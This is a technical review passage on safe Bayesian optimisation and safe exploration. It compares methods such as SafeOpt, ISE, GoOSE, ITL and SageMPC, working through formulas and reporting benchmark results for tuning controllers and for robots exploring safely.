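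Chen and Fuge tested their method on a function with three separate feasible regions. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted feasible points that are correct with the share of feasible points found. Their method scored 0.90 after 350 queries. The straddle rule, which has to search within a box the user chooses, scored 0.82 when the box fitted the regions closely, 0.71 when it was too large, and 0.34 when it cut off part of them. On the engineering problem of finding the permitted breadth and height of a loaded beam, Chen and Fuge's method scored 0.933 after 242 queries.

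A safe method starting in one of the three regions would never have found the other two. Finding all three required infeasible samples, which are harmless when a computer checks the design of a beam but would not be on the pendulum or in a patient.

### Computing the expanders

SafeOpt's expander test depends on L, which is hard to choose. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) argues that an L derived from the kernel assumption is usually so large that it is "prohibitive for expansion". With a fixed L, the test also can't take advantage of places where the data show that the function is nearly flat. On a grid with spacing τ, a point next to the edge is an expander only if u_n(x) ≥ Lτ, so a very large L can leave no expanders, which stops exploration.

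*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces L‖x − x′‖ in the test with the kernel-based bound on |q(x) − q(x′)| given earlier. For the squared exponential kernel, this bound levels off at about 1.41 times the function's norm as the points get farther apart, while the Lipschitz term keeps growing. Its test therefore misses fewer expanders, but the experimenter has to know the norm instead of L.

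If the experimenter certifies points by the lower bound alone, the computer needs a test that doesn't use L. The StageOpt paper describes one that simulates a measurement. For each certified point x, the computer updates the Gaussian process as if a noise-free measurement of q(x) had returned u_n(x), then checks whether any uncertified point now has a lower bound of at least zero.

For intervals of the form μ_n ± √β_n · σ_n with β_n held fixed, the standard update formulas give the new lower bound at x′ directly. If ρ is the correlation between the model's errors at x and at x′, it is

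μ_n(x′) + √β_n · σ_n(x′) · (ρ − √(1 − ρ²)).

With ρ = 0, the lower bound does not change. It rises to the current mean when ρ = 0.71 and to the current upper bound when ρ = 1. A point can therefore be an expander only if the model's errors there are correlated strongly enough with its errors at some uncertified point.

The computer has to check each certified point against every uncertified point. On SafeOpt's 50-by-50 grid, with half the points certified, that is about 1.6 million pairs per round. In six dimensions, a grid with 50 points per side has about 16 billion points, too many for the computer to list. For continuous spaces, Berkenkamp and colleagues mention only heuristic extensions. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* still uses expanders and possible best points as its candidates.

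Prajapat and colleagues offer a test that is much easier to compute. They enlarge the pessimistic set with certified balls, then define an expander as any point x of the enlarged set with l_n(x) ≤ 0. Such a point is certified by the ball around a neighbouring point, not by its own lower bound. In the single-sample example with L = 1 per length scale, the expanders form a band between about 0.37 and 0.6 length scales from the sample. By SafeOpt's definition, every point of the region would be an expander, because the upper bounds are still so high. As L grows, the band shrinks to the boundary, so a large L does not stop exploration, whereas in SafeOpt it can. The test needs only the bound at x, so a numerical optimizer can search a continuous space without a list of points.

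Another way to avoid a list is to explore along one line at a time, as in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019). On a line, the certified region is an interval and only its two ends can be expanders, so each round takes little computation in any number of dimensions. The method is better suited to finding the best setting than to certifying a large region, because each line crosses the region's boundary at only two points.

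Ignoring the interior also helps less in high dimensions, because more of the region lies near its edge. In a square, 36% of the area is within a tenth of a side length of the edge. In a six-dimensional cube, 74% of the volume is that close.

Finally, SafeOpt calculates how many points each expander could add but uses only whether that number is above zero. Between an expander that could add one point and another that could add a hundred, it prefers the one with the wider confidence interval. This rule guarantees that the region eventually grows, but it isn't designed to maximize the rate of growth.

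### Tuning antennas with borrowed data

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) tunes the tilt and beamwidth of antennas in mobile networks, where a single trial can take up to a day and must not leave too many users without an acceptable signal. Its method, CoSBO, runs Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt, which uses lower bounds to certify settings and simulated updates to find expanders. CoSBO also gives the model ten data points from another antenna before the first trial.

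Finding a similar antenna is hard when the new one has no data yet. CoSBO compares the antennas on a different setting. If two antennas respond alike to changes in beamwidth, for example, it assumes they also respond alike to changes in tilt. The model treats the borrowed data as less certain than the new antenna's own measurements.

In one example, the borrowed data produced three separate certified regions, and CoSBO explored all of them. Li and colleagues crossed a gap in the same way, and the reliability of the new certificates again depends on how similar the two antennas are. Castell Blasco and Bouton leave a minimum similarity requirement to future work.

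In tests on 15 simulated networks with ten starting points each, CoSBO found the best tilt setting about seven trials earlier than the same algorithm without borrowed data, which could save a week on a real network. For beamwidth, the two algorithms performed almost alike, with CoSBO slightly ahead early on. Borrowing data from the least similar antennas instead neither helped nor hurt.

These results measure the quality of the settings found, not the size of the certified region. The researchers also made the simulated task easier by scaling each function by its true minimum and maximum, which an operator would have to estimate. In another test, raising the kernel's length scale from 1 to 4 made CoSBO explore further from the known data, but with a higher risk of choosing an unsafe setting. Schillinger and colleagues found the same danger with length scales that were too long.

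## Choosing samples by what they reveal about safety or a goal

SafeOpt and StageOpt choose among the expanders by the width of the confidence interval, which measures uncertainty about the value of q. But the experimenter mainly wants to know whether q is at least zero. A point whose interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9 is safe wherever in the interval the true value lies, while a point whose interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 could be safe or unsafe, even though its interval is a seventh as wide.

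The experimenter can sample only certified points and has to learn about undecided points from those measurements. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) therefore calculate how much a measurement at a certified point x would reveal about whether another point z is safe. Their method, Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), samples at the x where this amount is largest.

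### Information about a label

Each point z has a label, safe or unsafe. Under the Gaussian process, the probability that z is unsafe is

p_n(z) = Φ(−μ_n(z) / σ_n(z)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The entropy of the label measures how uncertain it is:

H_n(z) = p · ln(1/p) + (1 − p) · ln(1/(1 − p)), with p = p_n(z).

It is zero when the label is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when both labels are equally likely. The value of measuring at x is the expected drop in this entropy:

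I_n(x, z) = H_n(z) − E[H_{n+1}(z)],

where E averages over the values that the model predicts for a measurement at x. ISE searches over all certified x and all z together for the pair with the largest I_n(x, z), and the experimenter measures at that x.

The average has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a bell curve that nearly coincides with it:

H_n(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c · m²), with m = μ_n(z)/σ_n(z) and c = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.46.

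At m = 2, for example, the exact entropy is 0.109 and the approximation gives 0.110. A measurement at x shifts the mean at z by a normally distributed amount, and the average of a bell curve over a normal distribution has an exact formula. Let r be the model's correlation between the noisy measurement at x and the true value q(z). The formula then simplifies to

E[H_{n+1}(z)] ≈ ln 2 · √((1 − r²)/(1 − κr²)) · exp(−c · m²/(1 − κr²)), with κ = 1 − 2c ≈ 0.08.

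If r = 0, the measurement gives no information about z, so the entropy stays the same. If r = 1, the measurement determines the label, so the expected entropy is zero.

In the earlier example of a single sample with value 0.8 and noise variance 0.01, the certified region ends about 0.37 length scales from the sample. The model gives a point one length scale from the sample a 27% probability of being unsafe, so the entropy there is 0.587. The table shows what one more measurement would reveal about that point.

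| Next measurement | r² | Expected entropy afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first sample again | 0.003 | 0.586 | 0.001 |
| At the edge of the certified region | 0.72 | 0.316 | 0.27 |
| At the edge, if the noise variance there were 1 | 0.09 | 0.560 | 0.03 |

Measuring at the edge is far more informative than repeating the first sample, and ISE selects the edge without a separate test for expanders. The last row shows the effect of noise. SafeOpt's interval at the edge is equally wide at both noise levels, so its rule would not distinguish a precise sensor from a poor one, whereas ISE includes the noise in r.

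### What replaces the Lipschitz constant and the grid

SafeOpt needs L to determine which uncertified points a measurement could certify. ISE instead uses the correlation r, which is computed from the kernel and the data. Bottero and colleagues also certify points by the lower bound alone, so ISE does not use L at all. This makes the kernel more important, because a length scale that is too long distorts both the certified region and the choice of samples.

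The formula for the expected entropy is smooth in x and z, so a numerical optimizer can vary both continuously instead of choosing from a list of points. But it has to search over twice as many variables as the problem has dimensions (12 for a six-dimensional problem), and it may stop at a pair that is only locally optimal. Exploration then needs more samples, but this doesn't affect safety because x must be a certified point.

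ISE values learning that a point z is unsafe as much as learning that it is safe, so it does not directly maximize the growth of the safe region. It also scores each x by only the single z about which x reveals most, so a measurement that could determine whether one point is safe can outrank one that would reveal a little about a hundred points. Averaging over all z would avoid this, but the integral is intractable. Bottero and colleagues expect the chosen x to be informative on average too, because neighbouring points behave alike.

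Their 2022 theorem shows that if the certified region stops growing, the model's variance eventually falls below any chosen level throughout the region. With a noise variance of 0.01 and predicted means of up to 1, the formula requires more than 10²¹ samples to guarantee a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere in the region. The number is this large because labels deep inside the region are already almost certain, so ISE gains almost nothing by sampling there. The theorem therefore shows that ISE will not neglect any part of the region forever, but the required number of samples is too large to help with planning an experiment.

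### Comparisons by dimension

Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt's expansion stage. They gave StageOpt the same lower-bound test for certifying points, so the two methods differed mainly in how they chose samples. They also tested the variant that finds expanders by simulating a measurement instead of using L.

| Dimensions | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05 | StageOpt expanded poorly when L was too high or too low |
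| 2 | 100 random functions, 100 samples each | ISE did at least as well as StageOpt with any tested L, and about as well as simulated measurements |
| 3 | Controller settings for a pole balanced on a cart | ISE and StageOpt were about equal, and both found the whole safe set |
| 5 | A sum of three bumps | ISE kept enlarging the region; no comparison with StageOpt |
| 9 and 10 | A sum of several bumps, with more noise in one half of the space | ISE found better settings sooner than both alternatives |

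The one-dimensional function is safe everywhere, but its safety margin shrinks towards 0.05 as x increases. When L was too low, StageOpt treated nearly every point as an expander and took needless samples where the margin was large. When L was too high, no expanders were left once the margin became small.

In two and three dimensions, a good choice of L or the simulated-measurement test removed most or all of the difference between ISE and the other methods. ISE's advantage there is that the experimenter has one fewer number to choose. The tests in nine and ten dimensions favoured ISE by design, because the noise was uneven and the other methods ignore noise when they choose samples. In those tests, Bottero and colleagues also searched along one random line at a time and measured the quality of the best setting found, not the size of the safe region. Their experiments therefore don't show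 that ISE enlarges the region faster than the other methods in more than two dimensions.

### Adding a search for the best setting

ISE uses every sample to learn about safety, even when the experimenter mainly wants a good setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure of how much sampling at x would reveal about the highest quality that the experimenter can safely reach. Its algorithm, ISE-BO, calculates both quantities at every certified point and samples where the larger of the two is highest.

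Both gains are amounts of information, so the algorithm does not have to compare quantities in different units, such as a temperature and a gripping force, which Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt may have to do. The paper still advises putting the quality and safety functions on a similar scale.

The safety part is needed because the best setting may lie beyond an uninteresting edge of the certified region. In one example, the seed is at 0 and a moderately good setting is at −2.5. A better one lies to the right, beyond a stretch from 0 to 2.3 where the safety margin is very thin. ISE-BO first learns about the setting on the left, and then measuring at the right-hand edge becomes more informative. An algorithm that looks only for the best setting within the certified region takes most of its samples around −2.5. SafeOpt crosses the stretch quickly only with a suitable L.

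ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well on random two-dimensional functions and a simulated rotary pendulum. ISE-BO did better in four and six dimensions, where the noise was again uneven. On the random functions, the methods restricted to certified points rarely took unsafe samples, while an unrestricted search took them hundreds of times as often.

The 2024 paper also strengthens the guarantee by proving that, for a finite list of points, sampling by ISE alone eventually certifies a reachable region with probability at least 1 − δ. Bottero and colleagues define that region by starting from the seed and repeatedly adding the points that every accurate model would certify. A model counts as accurate if its intervals always contain the true values and its error margin is at most ε throughout the set built so far. The region is the counterpart of SafeOpt's closure, with the kernel in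 place of L. The proof doesn't cover the continuous spaces for which the method is designed.

### Exploring only towards a target

An experimenter who already has a particular setting in mind may need to know only whether that setting is safe. GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), the algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, is built for this case. One cycle goes as follows:

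1. Another algorithm, which need not know anything about safety, proposes a target from the optimistic set, which here contains every point that the experimenter might still be able to certify by expanding step by step from the certified region.
2. If the target is already certified, the experimenter measures it.
3. If not, the computer ranks the undecided points, for example by their distance from the target. It finds the highest-ranked ones that a measurement might certify in one step, and the experimenter measures the most uncertain certified point that could do so. Points with an interval narrower than ε do not qualify.
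4. The experimenter repeats the third step until the target is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. In the latter case, the other algorithm proposes a new target.

In the earlier example on a line, with L = 2 and the true edge at 1.2, GoOSE needs three samples to move the edge of the certified region past a target of 0.65, and then it stops exploring. A full expansion needs nine samples to come within 0.1 of the true edge. But if the target is 1.5, which is unsafe, GoOSE needs about ten samples, because it can rule out the target only when the margin at the edge has fallen below ε. By then it has explored nearly the whole reachable region.

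The paper compares GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt by regret, which is how far the settings tried fall short of the best reachable one. Average regret fell faster with GoOSE than with either of the others on 40 random functions in one dimension and 10 in two. The difference was larger in two dimensions, where the edge of the safe region is longer and more of it is irrelevant to finding the best setting. The paper doesn't report how many samples GoOSE saves compared with StageOpt.

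The paper compares GoOSE with SMDP, an earlier method that explores without regard to a goal. On simulated grid maps, GoOSE needed about 40% as many samples as SMDP to find a first safe path to a fixed destination. On maps of Mars with a limit on slope, it needed 30% as many. These figures show how much knowing the goal can reduce sampling compared with exploring everything, but StageOpt might have needed fewer samples than SMDP.

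*Transductive Active Learning* criticises GoOSE for the weakness shown in the unsafe-target example. If the proposed target is far away and turns out to be poor, GoOSE may measure nearly every certified point to within ε before dropping the target, and so may do no better than SafeOpt. In the paper's tests, GoOSE did not expand the safe region far enough in a one-dimensional problem or when tuning a simulated quadcopter.

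*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* proves that, for any ranking, GoOSE is safe with probability at least 1 − δ and its worst-case number of samples is bounded by what full exploration may need. A bad ranking can therefore slow exploration, but it doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. Full expansion is still the better aim when the goal is to find the safe region itself, such as the speeds at which a quadrotor can safely fly, or when nobody knows which settings people will want later. A long series of targets in different directions would lead GoOSE to explore most of the region anyway, in an order that suits each target in turn.

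### Learning about points that cannot be sampled

*Transductive Active Learning* treats these problems as cases of a more general one, in which the experimenter can sample one set of points and wants to learn about another, the targets. The two sets may overlap or be separate. In safe exploration, the experimenter can sample only the certified region. The targets can be all undecided points if the goal is to enlarge that region, or only the points that might be both safe and best if the goal is to find the best setting.

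The paper analyses two rules for choosing the sample. Information-based transductive learning (ITL) picks the x that reveals most about the values of q at all targets together. For a Gaussian process, this information is

½ ln(V(x) / V(x | targets)),

where V(x) is the variance of the next measurement at x, and V(x | targets) is what that variance would be if the values at the targets were already known. If knowing the targets would make the measurement predictable, the measurement must say a lot about the targets. Variance-based transductive learning (VTL) picks the x that most reduces the sum of the targets' variances.

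Unlike ISE, both rules measure uncertainty about values. They avoid the problem from the start of this section through the choice of targets, which need not include points that are already certified. If the targets included every point the experimenter can sample and the noise were the same everywhere, ITL would be the maximum-uncertainty rule.

#### How much the certified region can reveal

Some uncertainty about a target would remain even if the experimenter knew q exactly throughout the certified region. *Transductive Active Learning* calls this the irreducible uncertainty, η²(z), and proves a bound of the form

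σ_n²(z) ≤ η²(z) + C · γ_n/√n

for every target z, with a constant C. The paper's own version is tighter, because it replaces γ_n with the most that n samples in the certified region can reveal about the targets alone. The bound requires that each further sample adds less than it would have added earlier. This holds exactly for ITL if the targets include every point that the experimenter can sample, and otherwise only approximately.

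The kernel determines how large the irreducible part is. If the certified region is a stretch of a line and the kernel is a rough one, exp(−d/ℓ) for points a distance d apart, only the value at the edge helps predict the function beyond it. The irreducible variance at a distance d past the edge is then 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ), which is 18% of the original variance at a tenth of a length scale and 86% at a full length scale. With the squared exponential kernel, exact knowledge of any stretch would in theory determine the whole function, but noise makes this useless far from the samples. With either kernel, certifying a new point can make further targets easier to learn about, because the experimenter can then sample there.

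#### Expansion in several steps

SafeOpt counts a point as an expander only if a single measurement there could certify a new point, even when it checks this by simulating the measurement. Suppose the mean at an undecided point is 0.1, the error margin is 0.5, and the model's errors at this point have a correlation of 0.5 with those at a certified point x. If a noise-free measurement at x returned its upper bound, the lower bound at the undecided point would rise from −0.4 to about −0.08. That is still negative, so this point does not make x an expander, although measuring at x would remove a quarter of the variance at the undecided point and a second measurement elsewhere might then certify it. ITL and VTL take such partial progress into account.

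This made a difference in a one-dimensional test, where finding the best setting depended on enlarging the certified region. The version of SafeOpt with simulated measurements did not expand the region far enough, and the versions that use L were slower than ITL, even when they knew the true L. ISE did poorly on a two-dimensional problem because it kept expanding in directions that could not contain the best setting. On a simulated quadcopter with four parameters to tune, ITL and VTL again did as well as or better than the alternatives. VTL did slightly better than ITL overall, which the paper attributes to certification depending on the variance at each point separately.

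The tests also included a variant of ITL that gives more weight to targets more likely to be the best safe setting. It was faster on the easy two-dimensional problem but slower where expansion was difficult. An experimenter who wants the largest possible region should therefore avoid concentrating too early on the most promising targets.

Another test had three separate safe areas, with seed points in only two of them. The experimenter chose a kernel that encoded the function's wave-like shape. ITL targeted the undecided points, sampled the peaks of the known waves, and certified part of the third area within 100 samples. SafeOpt, restricted to expanders, never reached the third area because its certified balls cannot cross an unsafe gap. ITL's success depended on the kernel being right about the third area, just as Li and colleagues depended on the data they borrowed from a related task.

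ITL is also useful where safety is not a concern. *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses it to choose examples for fine-tuning a neural network for a specific task, and reports that this makes the training substantially more efficient.

### Testing a controller before it runs a plant

Sometimes the target is a decision. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, consider an operator who has a controller trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error towards a reward. The operator has to decide whether it may run an industrial plant. Here x describes the conditions that the controller has to withstand, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. The controller gets a score for each x that combines its violations, its worst results and its recovery time, and it fails when the score is below 0.8. With q as the score minus 0.8, the next test is at the x with the highest

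−|μ_n(x)| + 2σ_n(x) + c_n · w(x).

The first term favours conditions close to the boundary between success and failure, and the second favours uncertain ones. Together they are almost the straddle rule. The third term accounts for relevance to the decision through w(x), which is large for conditions the plant is likely to meet, according to a distribution the operator specifies in advance. The third term's weight, c_n, rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search.

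All of these tests are simulations, run on a detailed model of a paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant. A failure wastes only computing time, and the formula does not keep the tests on the safe side of the boundary. Like other level-set rules, it is therefore unsuitable for choosing experiments on a real machine.

DEPLOY-RL needed an average of 152 simulated runs per controller, compared with 185 for the straddle rule and 280 and 320 for two other methods. The roughly twofold reduction in the paper's abstract is therefore relative to the two weaker methods, and the reduction relative to the straddle rule is 18%. The relevance term seems to improve decisions about which controllers to approve more than it reduces the number of runs. Removing it raised the share of approved controllers that fail from 4.4% to 8.2%.

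Adding relevance as a separate term has a drawback. Jang and colleagues scale the terms so that the first is at most about 1 in size and the second at most 2, but w can be as large as 5, so the third can approach 10. The first two terms change as results come in, while w stays the same. If some conditions are much more likely than others, the rule may keep testing the likelier ones after their outcome is clear. Multiplying the uncertainty by the relevance would avoid this, because the product shrinks as the uncertainty does.

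The tests near the boundary over-represent difficult conditions, so they don't directly measure how often a controller would fail in use. Jang and colleagues therefore calibrate the decision on separate controllers and on fresh conditions drawn from the operator's distribution. The decision is whether to deploy the controller, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller instead. Under their assumptions, the probability of approving a controller that fails in more than 5% of the specified conditions is at most 10%.

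That guarantee applies to the simulator and the specified distribution. When conditions differed from that distribution by 30%, the share of approved controllers that failed rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

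## Reaching a sample point and returning safely

SafeOpt and the methods that build on it choose a sample point and assume that the experimenter can measure there next. This assumption holds when the point is a controller setting, which an engineer can change between trials. When the point is a physical location, a robot has to travel to it and stay safe on the way. The robot also needs a safe way to continue afterwards, and whether one exists depends on its speed as well as its position.

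Suppose a cart moves along the line from the earlier worked example, where everything from 0 to 0.6 is certified, and its brakes slow it by at most 1 unit of speed per unit of time. At speed v, the cart needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. If it passes 0.4 at speed 1, its position is certified, but it cannot stop before 0.9. To stay within the certified region, it must pass 0.4 at a speed of at most 0.63, and it can measure at the edge only if it comes to a stop there.

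### Points from which the robot can return

Prajapat and colleagues make this requirement precise with what one can call a home set, H_n. It contains states that the robot already knows to be safe and among which it can stay for as long as it likes. A parked car, for example, can stay where it is. The robot must also be able to get safely from any home state to any other within a fixed time. For a time limit T and a set S of permitted states, the reachable and returnable set is

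R_T(H_n, S) = { z : some input takes the robot from H_n through z and back to H_n within time T, without leaving S }.

If S is the pessimistic set, this formula gives the points the robot may visit now. If S is the set where u_n(x) − ε ≥ 0, it gives the points the robot might be able to visit after more samples. A certified point can be missing from the points the robot may visit now because there is no safe way back from it or because the round trip takes longer than T.

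A pendulum that can only turn anticlockwise shows why a robot must keep away from some safe points. Suppose it starts at 0 degrees and an obstacle in an unknown position blocks the arc from 90 to 120 degrees. Every angle between 0 and 90 degrees is safe. But once the pendulum has left its starting point, the only way back leads round the full circle and through the obstacle. If it moves to 80 degrees to find out where the obstacle is, it learns this too late, because it cannot turn back. (If it had brakes, it could stop in front of the obstacle, but its exploration would end there.)

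No angle outside the home set is returnable for this pendulum, so a safe method never leaves the home set. Even without an obstacle, the method would have to certify the whole circle before the pendulum's first move. Prajapat and colleagues therefore guarantee safety for such systems but not full exploration. They show that the guarantee of full exploration covers locally controllable systems, which can reach every state near a planned path by changing their inputs slightly. These include cars, wheeled robots and drones.

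### From maps to continuous motion

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to moving robots. Its method is the SMDP method compared with GoOSE in the previous section. The robot moves between the cells of a map and knows where each move leads, but has to learn which cells are safe. After each sample, the computer finds the cells that the new bounds show to be safe and keeps those that the robot can both reach and return from through other safe cells.

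The computer finds the returnable cells by working backwards from the old certified region. It adds every newly safe cell from which one move leads into that region, then repeats this step with the enlarged set until there are no more cells to add. If a rover can slide down a bank but not climb it, a safe cell at the bottom counts as returnable only if another route leads back up.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık et al., 2019) covers the case where the robot does not know where its moves lead. The method relies on continuity alone, without a Gaussian process. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the results of a move can differ between neighbouring states, so one observed move shows roughly where the same move leads from nearby. If the constant is right, the safety guarantee is certain rather than highly probable.

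Maps become too large when motion is continuous. A car's state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. With 50 values for each, the map has 6.25 million cells, and the computer would have to recompute which cells are returnable after every sample. Prajapat and colleagues avoid computing the reachable and returnable set. Their planner looks for a single trajectory that starts in the home set, passes through a sample point and comes back, with l_n(x) ≥ 0 throughout. If such a trajectory exists, the sample point belongs to the set.

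### SageMPC step by step

SageMPC, the resulting algorithm, uses model predictive control, a standard technique in which a controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. The robot knows how it moves but not where the obstacles are. It has a goal, such as getting as close as possible to a given place, and repeats these steps:

1. The computer finds the optimistic goal, the best resting place among the points that the robot might still be able to visit and return from.
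2. It also finds the best resting place that the pessimistic set already allows. If this is at least as good, the robot goes there and stops exploring.
3. Otherwise the computer plans a trajectory from the robot's present state. The trajectory passes through a sample point where w_n is at least ε, as close as possible to the optimistic goal, and then leads back to the home set.
4. The robot drives to the sample point, takes the measurement and updates the bounds.
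5. It then plans again from where it is, without going home first.

The robot can always return home by following the second half of its last plan. That half was safe when it was planned, and it stays safe because the lower bound never decreases. If the robot can't reach any point with a width of at least ε from its current state, it takes this route home and starts again from there. Prajapat and colleagues report that this rarely happens.

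Earlier methods required the robot to measure at the point with the greatest width, which may be on the other side of the map. SageMPC accepts any point with a width of at least ε, so the robot can choose one on its way. Each such measurement provides enough information to limit the total number needed. To explore the whole region instead of heading for a goal, the robot sets its optimistic goal to the most uncertain point that it might be able to visit. It stops when no point that it can visit safely has a width of ε or more.

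The line example shows how much travel replanning can save. With L = 2, the experimenter needs nine samples to come within 0.1 of the true edge, each further out than the last. A cart that returns to 0 after every sample travels 12.7 in total, while one that goes on from each sample to the next and returns once at the end travels 2.2.

### Three variants over 40 runs

Prajapat and colleagues tested this saving on a simulated wheeled robot, with four runs on each of ten randomly generated maps. They compared three variants. The first, SageOC, returns to its starting state after every sample. The second, SageMPC, replans from its current state. The third also uses a Lipschitz constant to enlarge the pessimistic set with certified balls, and samples only at expanders.

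All three variants explored the largest region that the robot could safely reach, and none left the safe set. In the paper's box plot of finishing times, SageOC was the slowest, SageMPC was faster, and the variant with the Lipschitz constant was the fastest. One reason is that this variant ignores any remaining uncertainty in the interior, so it can stop sooner.

When the robot only had to reach a goal, the order was the same, but the Lipschitz constant helped less. A robot heading for a goal already samples mostly near the edge, so restricting it to expanders changes little.

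The test conditions were favourable. The robot knew its own motion exactly, and its measurement noise had a standard deviation of only 0.0001. The obstacles came from random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, which matched the model's assumptions. The third variant also had the true Lipschitz constant, which nobody would know in practice. The tests show how much replanning and the certified balls save, but they don't compare SageMPC with methods from other groups.

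A second set of simulations used a car, which cannot turn on the spot. The home set consisted of every state in which the car stands still well inside the pessimistic set. Returning home then meant braking to a halt, so the planner could look ahead 25 steps instead of 80. The car found its way through a cluttered area and around a large obstacle. In a third test the goal was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best place it could safely reach without exploring the whole map. It never left the safe set. The large obstacle required the most computation, because the car had to explore almost the whole area and took 146 samples. The slowest single plan took about a quarter of a second to compute.

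### When the robot does not know how it will move

SageMPC needs an exact model of how the robot moves to send it to a chosen sample point. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* considers the opposite case, where the obstacles and limits are known but the robot's motion has to be learned. For example, a drone may have a map of the room but no model of how air currents will push it. Such a robot may miss the sample point or stray from its route back.

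The robot therefore needs a plan that respects all limits and ends in the home set under every plausible model and every disturbance up to a known size. A model is plausible if all its predictions lie within the confidence intervals. The plan must also lead to a state where the motion is still uncertain, but this requirement is optimistic, since it only has to hold under one plausible model.

The paper proves that the robot always learns something from following an optimistic plan, even if its true motion differs from the prediction. If the robot roughly follows the predicted path, it reaches the uncertain state and measures there. If it ends up far from that path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the robot has collected data at that place.

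For this argument to work, the planner has to aim for more uncertainty than the robot needs to find. To be sure of a measurement with a width of at least ε_c, the robot has to head for a state where the width is at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w · (ε_c + η) · [1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)].

Here H is the number of steps in the plan and η is the largest possible disturbance. L limits how fast the paths of neighbouring states can separate, and L_w limits how fast the width changes from place to place. The sum in square brackets accounts for errors that grow with every step.

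With L = 1, L_w = 0.1, ε_c = 0.01 and no disturbance, ε_d is about 0.026 for a 10-step plan and 1.17 for a 50-step plan. Under the theorem, the robot may stop exploring when it finds no state with a width above ε_d, so with long plans it may stop while it still knows little about its motion. Disturbances also limit the accuracy the theorem can guarantee, however long the robot explores.

The practical algorithm, SageDynX, replans after each informative measurement and never has to restart from a fixed state. To learn only as much as the task requires, it compares the best performance that any plausible model allows with the performance it can already guarantee, and stops exploring once the two are close. It can't check every plausible model, so it draws a finite number of them from the Gaussian process and uses these to estimate where the robot might go.

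In simulations of a drone flying a heart-shaped path and a car following a race track, the paper compares SageDynX with a controller that does not learn and one that explores before performing the task. Regret is the distance from the path of a controller given the true dynamics. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative. Part of its advantage over the two-stage controller comes from the test, because that controller only explored for the first 500 steps with the drone and the first 1,000 with the car. An experimenter who wants the largest certified region would have to do that exploration anyway.

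### Random outcomes

A rover on sand may skid sideways even if it has a perfect model of its average motion. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* assumes that the robot knows the probabilities of such outcomes but has to learn which states are safe. An action is acceptable only if every state it might lead to is safe and allows a return.

Suppose an action takes the rover home with 90% probability and otherwise makes it slip onto a ledge that is safe but has no way off. The algorithm's first pass removes the ledge but keeps the rover's current state, because that state offers some chance of getting home and no risk of reaching an unsafe state. The second pass removes the current state too, because the slip would now lead outside the set of remaining states. The algorithm repeats these passes until nothing changes. From every remaining state, the rover gets home with probability 1, although there is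 no fixed limit on how long this takes.

This calculation needs a finite map. In continuous spaces, the paper drops the guarantee of return and requires only that the robot arrives safely. The Gaussian process predicts the safety value for the full set of states in which the robot might land, using the largest random spread of any action that leads there. Because the robot can get stuck, a second version reduces the confidence factor by 1% whenever it finds nothing more to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45.

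The baseline is a version of GoOSE that ignores randomness when it builds its safe set, but it checks that the next intended state is safe and replans if not. On the finite maps, the robot made the intended move with a probability of 35% and otherwise moved diagonally to one side or the other. A separate test used a simulated robot arm that had to push between bottles of unknown weight without tipping any beyond 18 degrees.

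| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Left the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite maps, 80 trials | Baseline | 35% | 65% |
| | *Safe Stochastic Explorer* | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous maps, 425 trials | Baseline | 42% | 50% |
| | *Safe Stochastic Explorer* | 70% | 7% |
| | The same with a falling confidence factor | 88% | 10% |
| Robot arm, 55 trials | Baseline | 36% | 51% |
| | *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, smaller assumed randomness | 82% | 4% |
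| | *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, larger assumed randomness | 76% | 0% |

The large differences from the baseline show that a robot cannot treat strongly random motion as exact. They are weaker evidence about sampling rules, because both methods choose sample points in the same way. On the continuous maps, about 23% of trials with a fixed confidence factor neither reached the goal nor ended in a violation. Letting the factor fall allowed most of these runs to reach the goal but raised the violation rate by 3 percentage points. The paper attributes the violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process parameters.

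The researchers also ran the method on a real robot arm, which moved between crisp tubes filled with different amounts of rock. In both arrangements, the arm reached the other side without tipping any tube too far, whereas an arm that went straight for the goal knocked them over. The safe region can shrink in this task because the objects move, so the robot again has no guaranteed way back.

### Choosing when to stop and reset

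Some experiments start afresh after every run. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, the experimenter knows neither the average motion nor the size of the random disturbances, and learns both by repeating the same control several times from the same starting conditions. Each experiment requires three choices: the control θ, the time t at which the new measurement counts, and the time T at which the run ends. The method picks the combination for which the model is most uncertain about the state at time t, subject to two conditions:

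- At every moment up to T, the system has to be in the safe region with a probability of at least 1 − α.
- At time T, it has to be in a region from which a reset is possible, with a probability of at least 1 − ξ.

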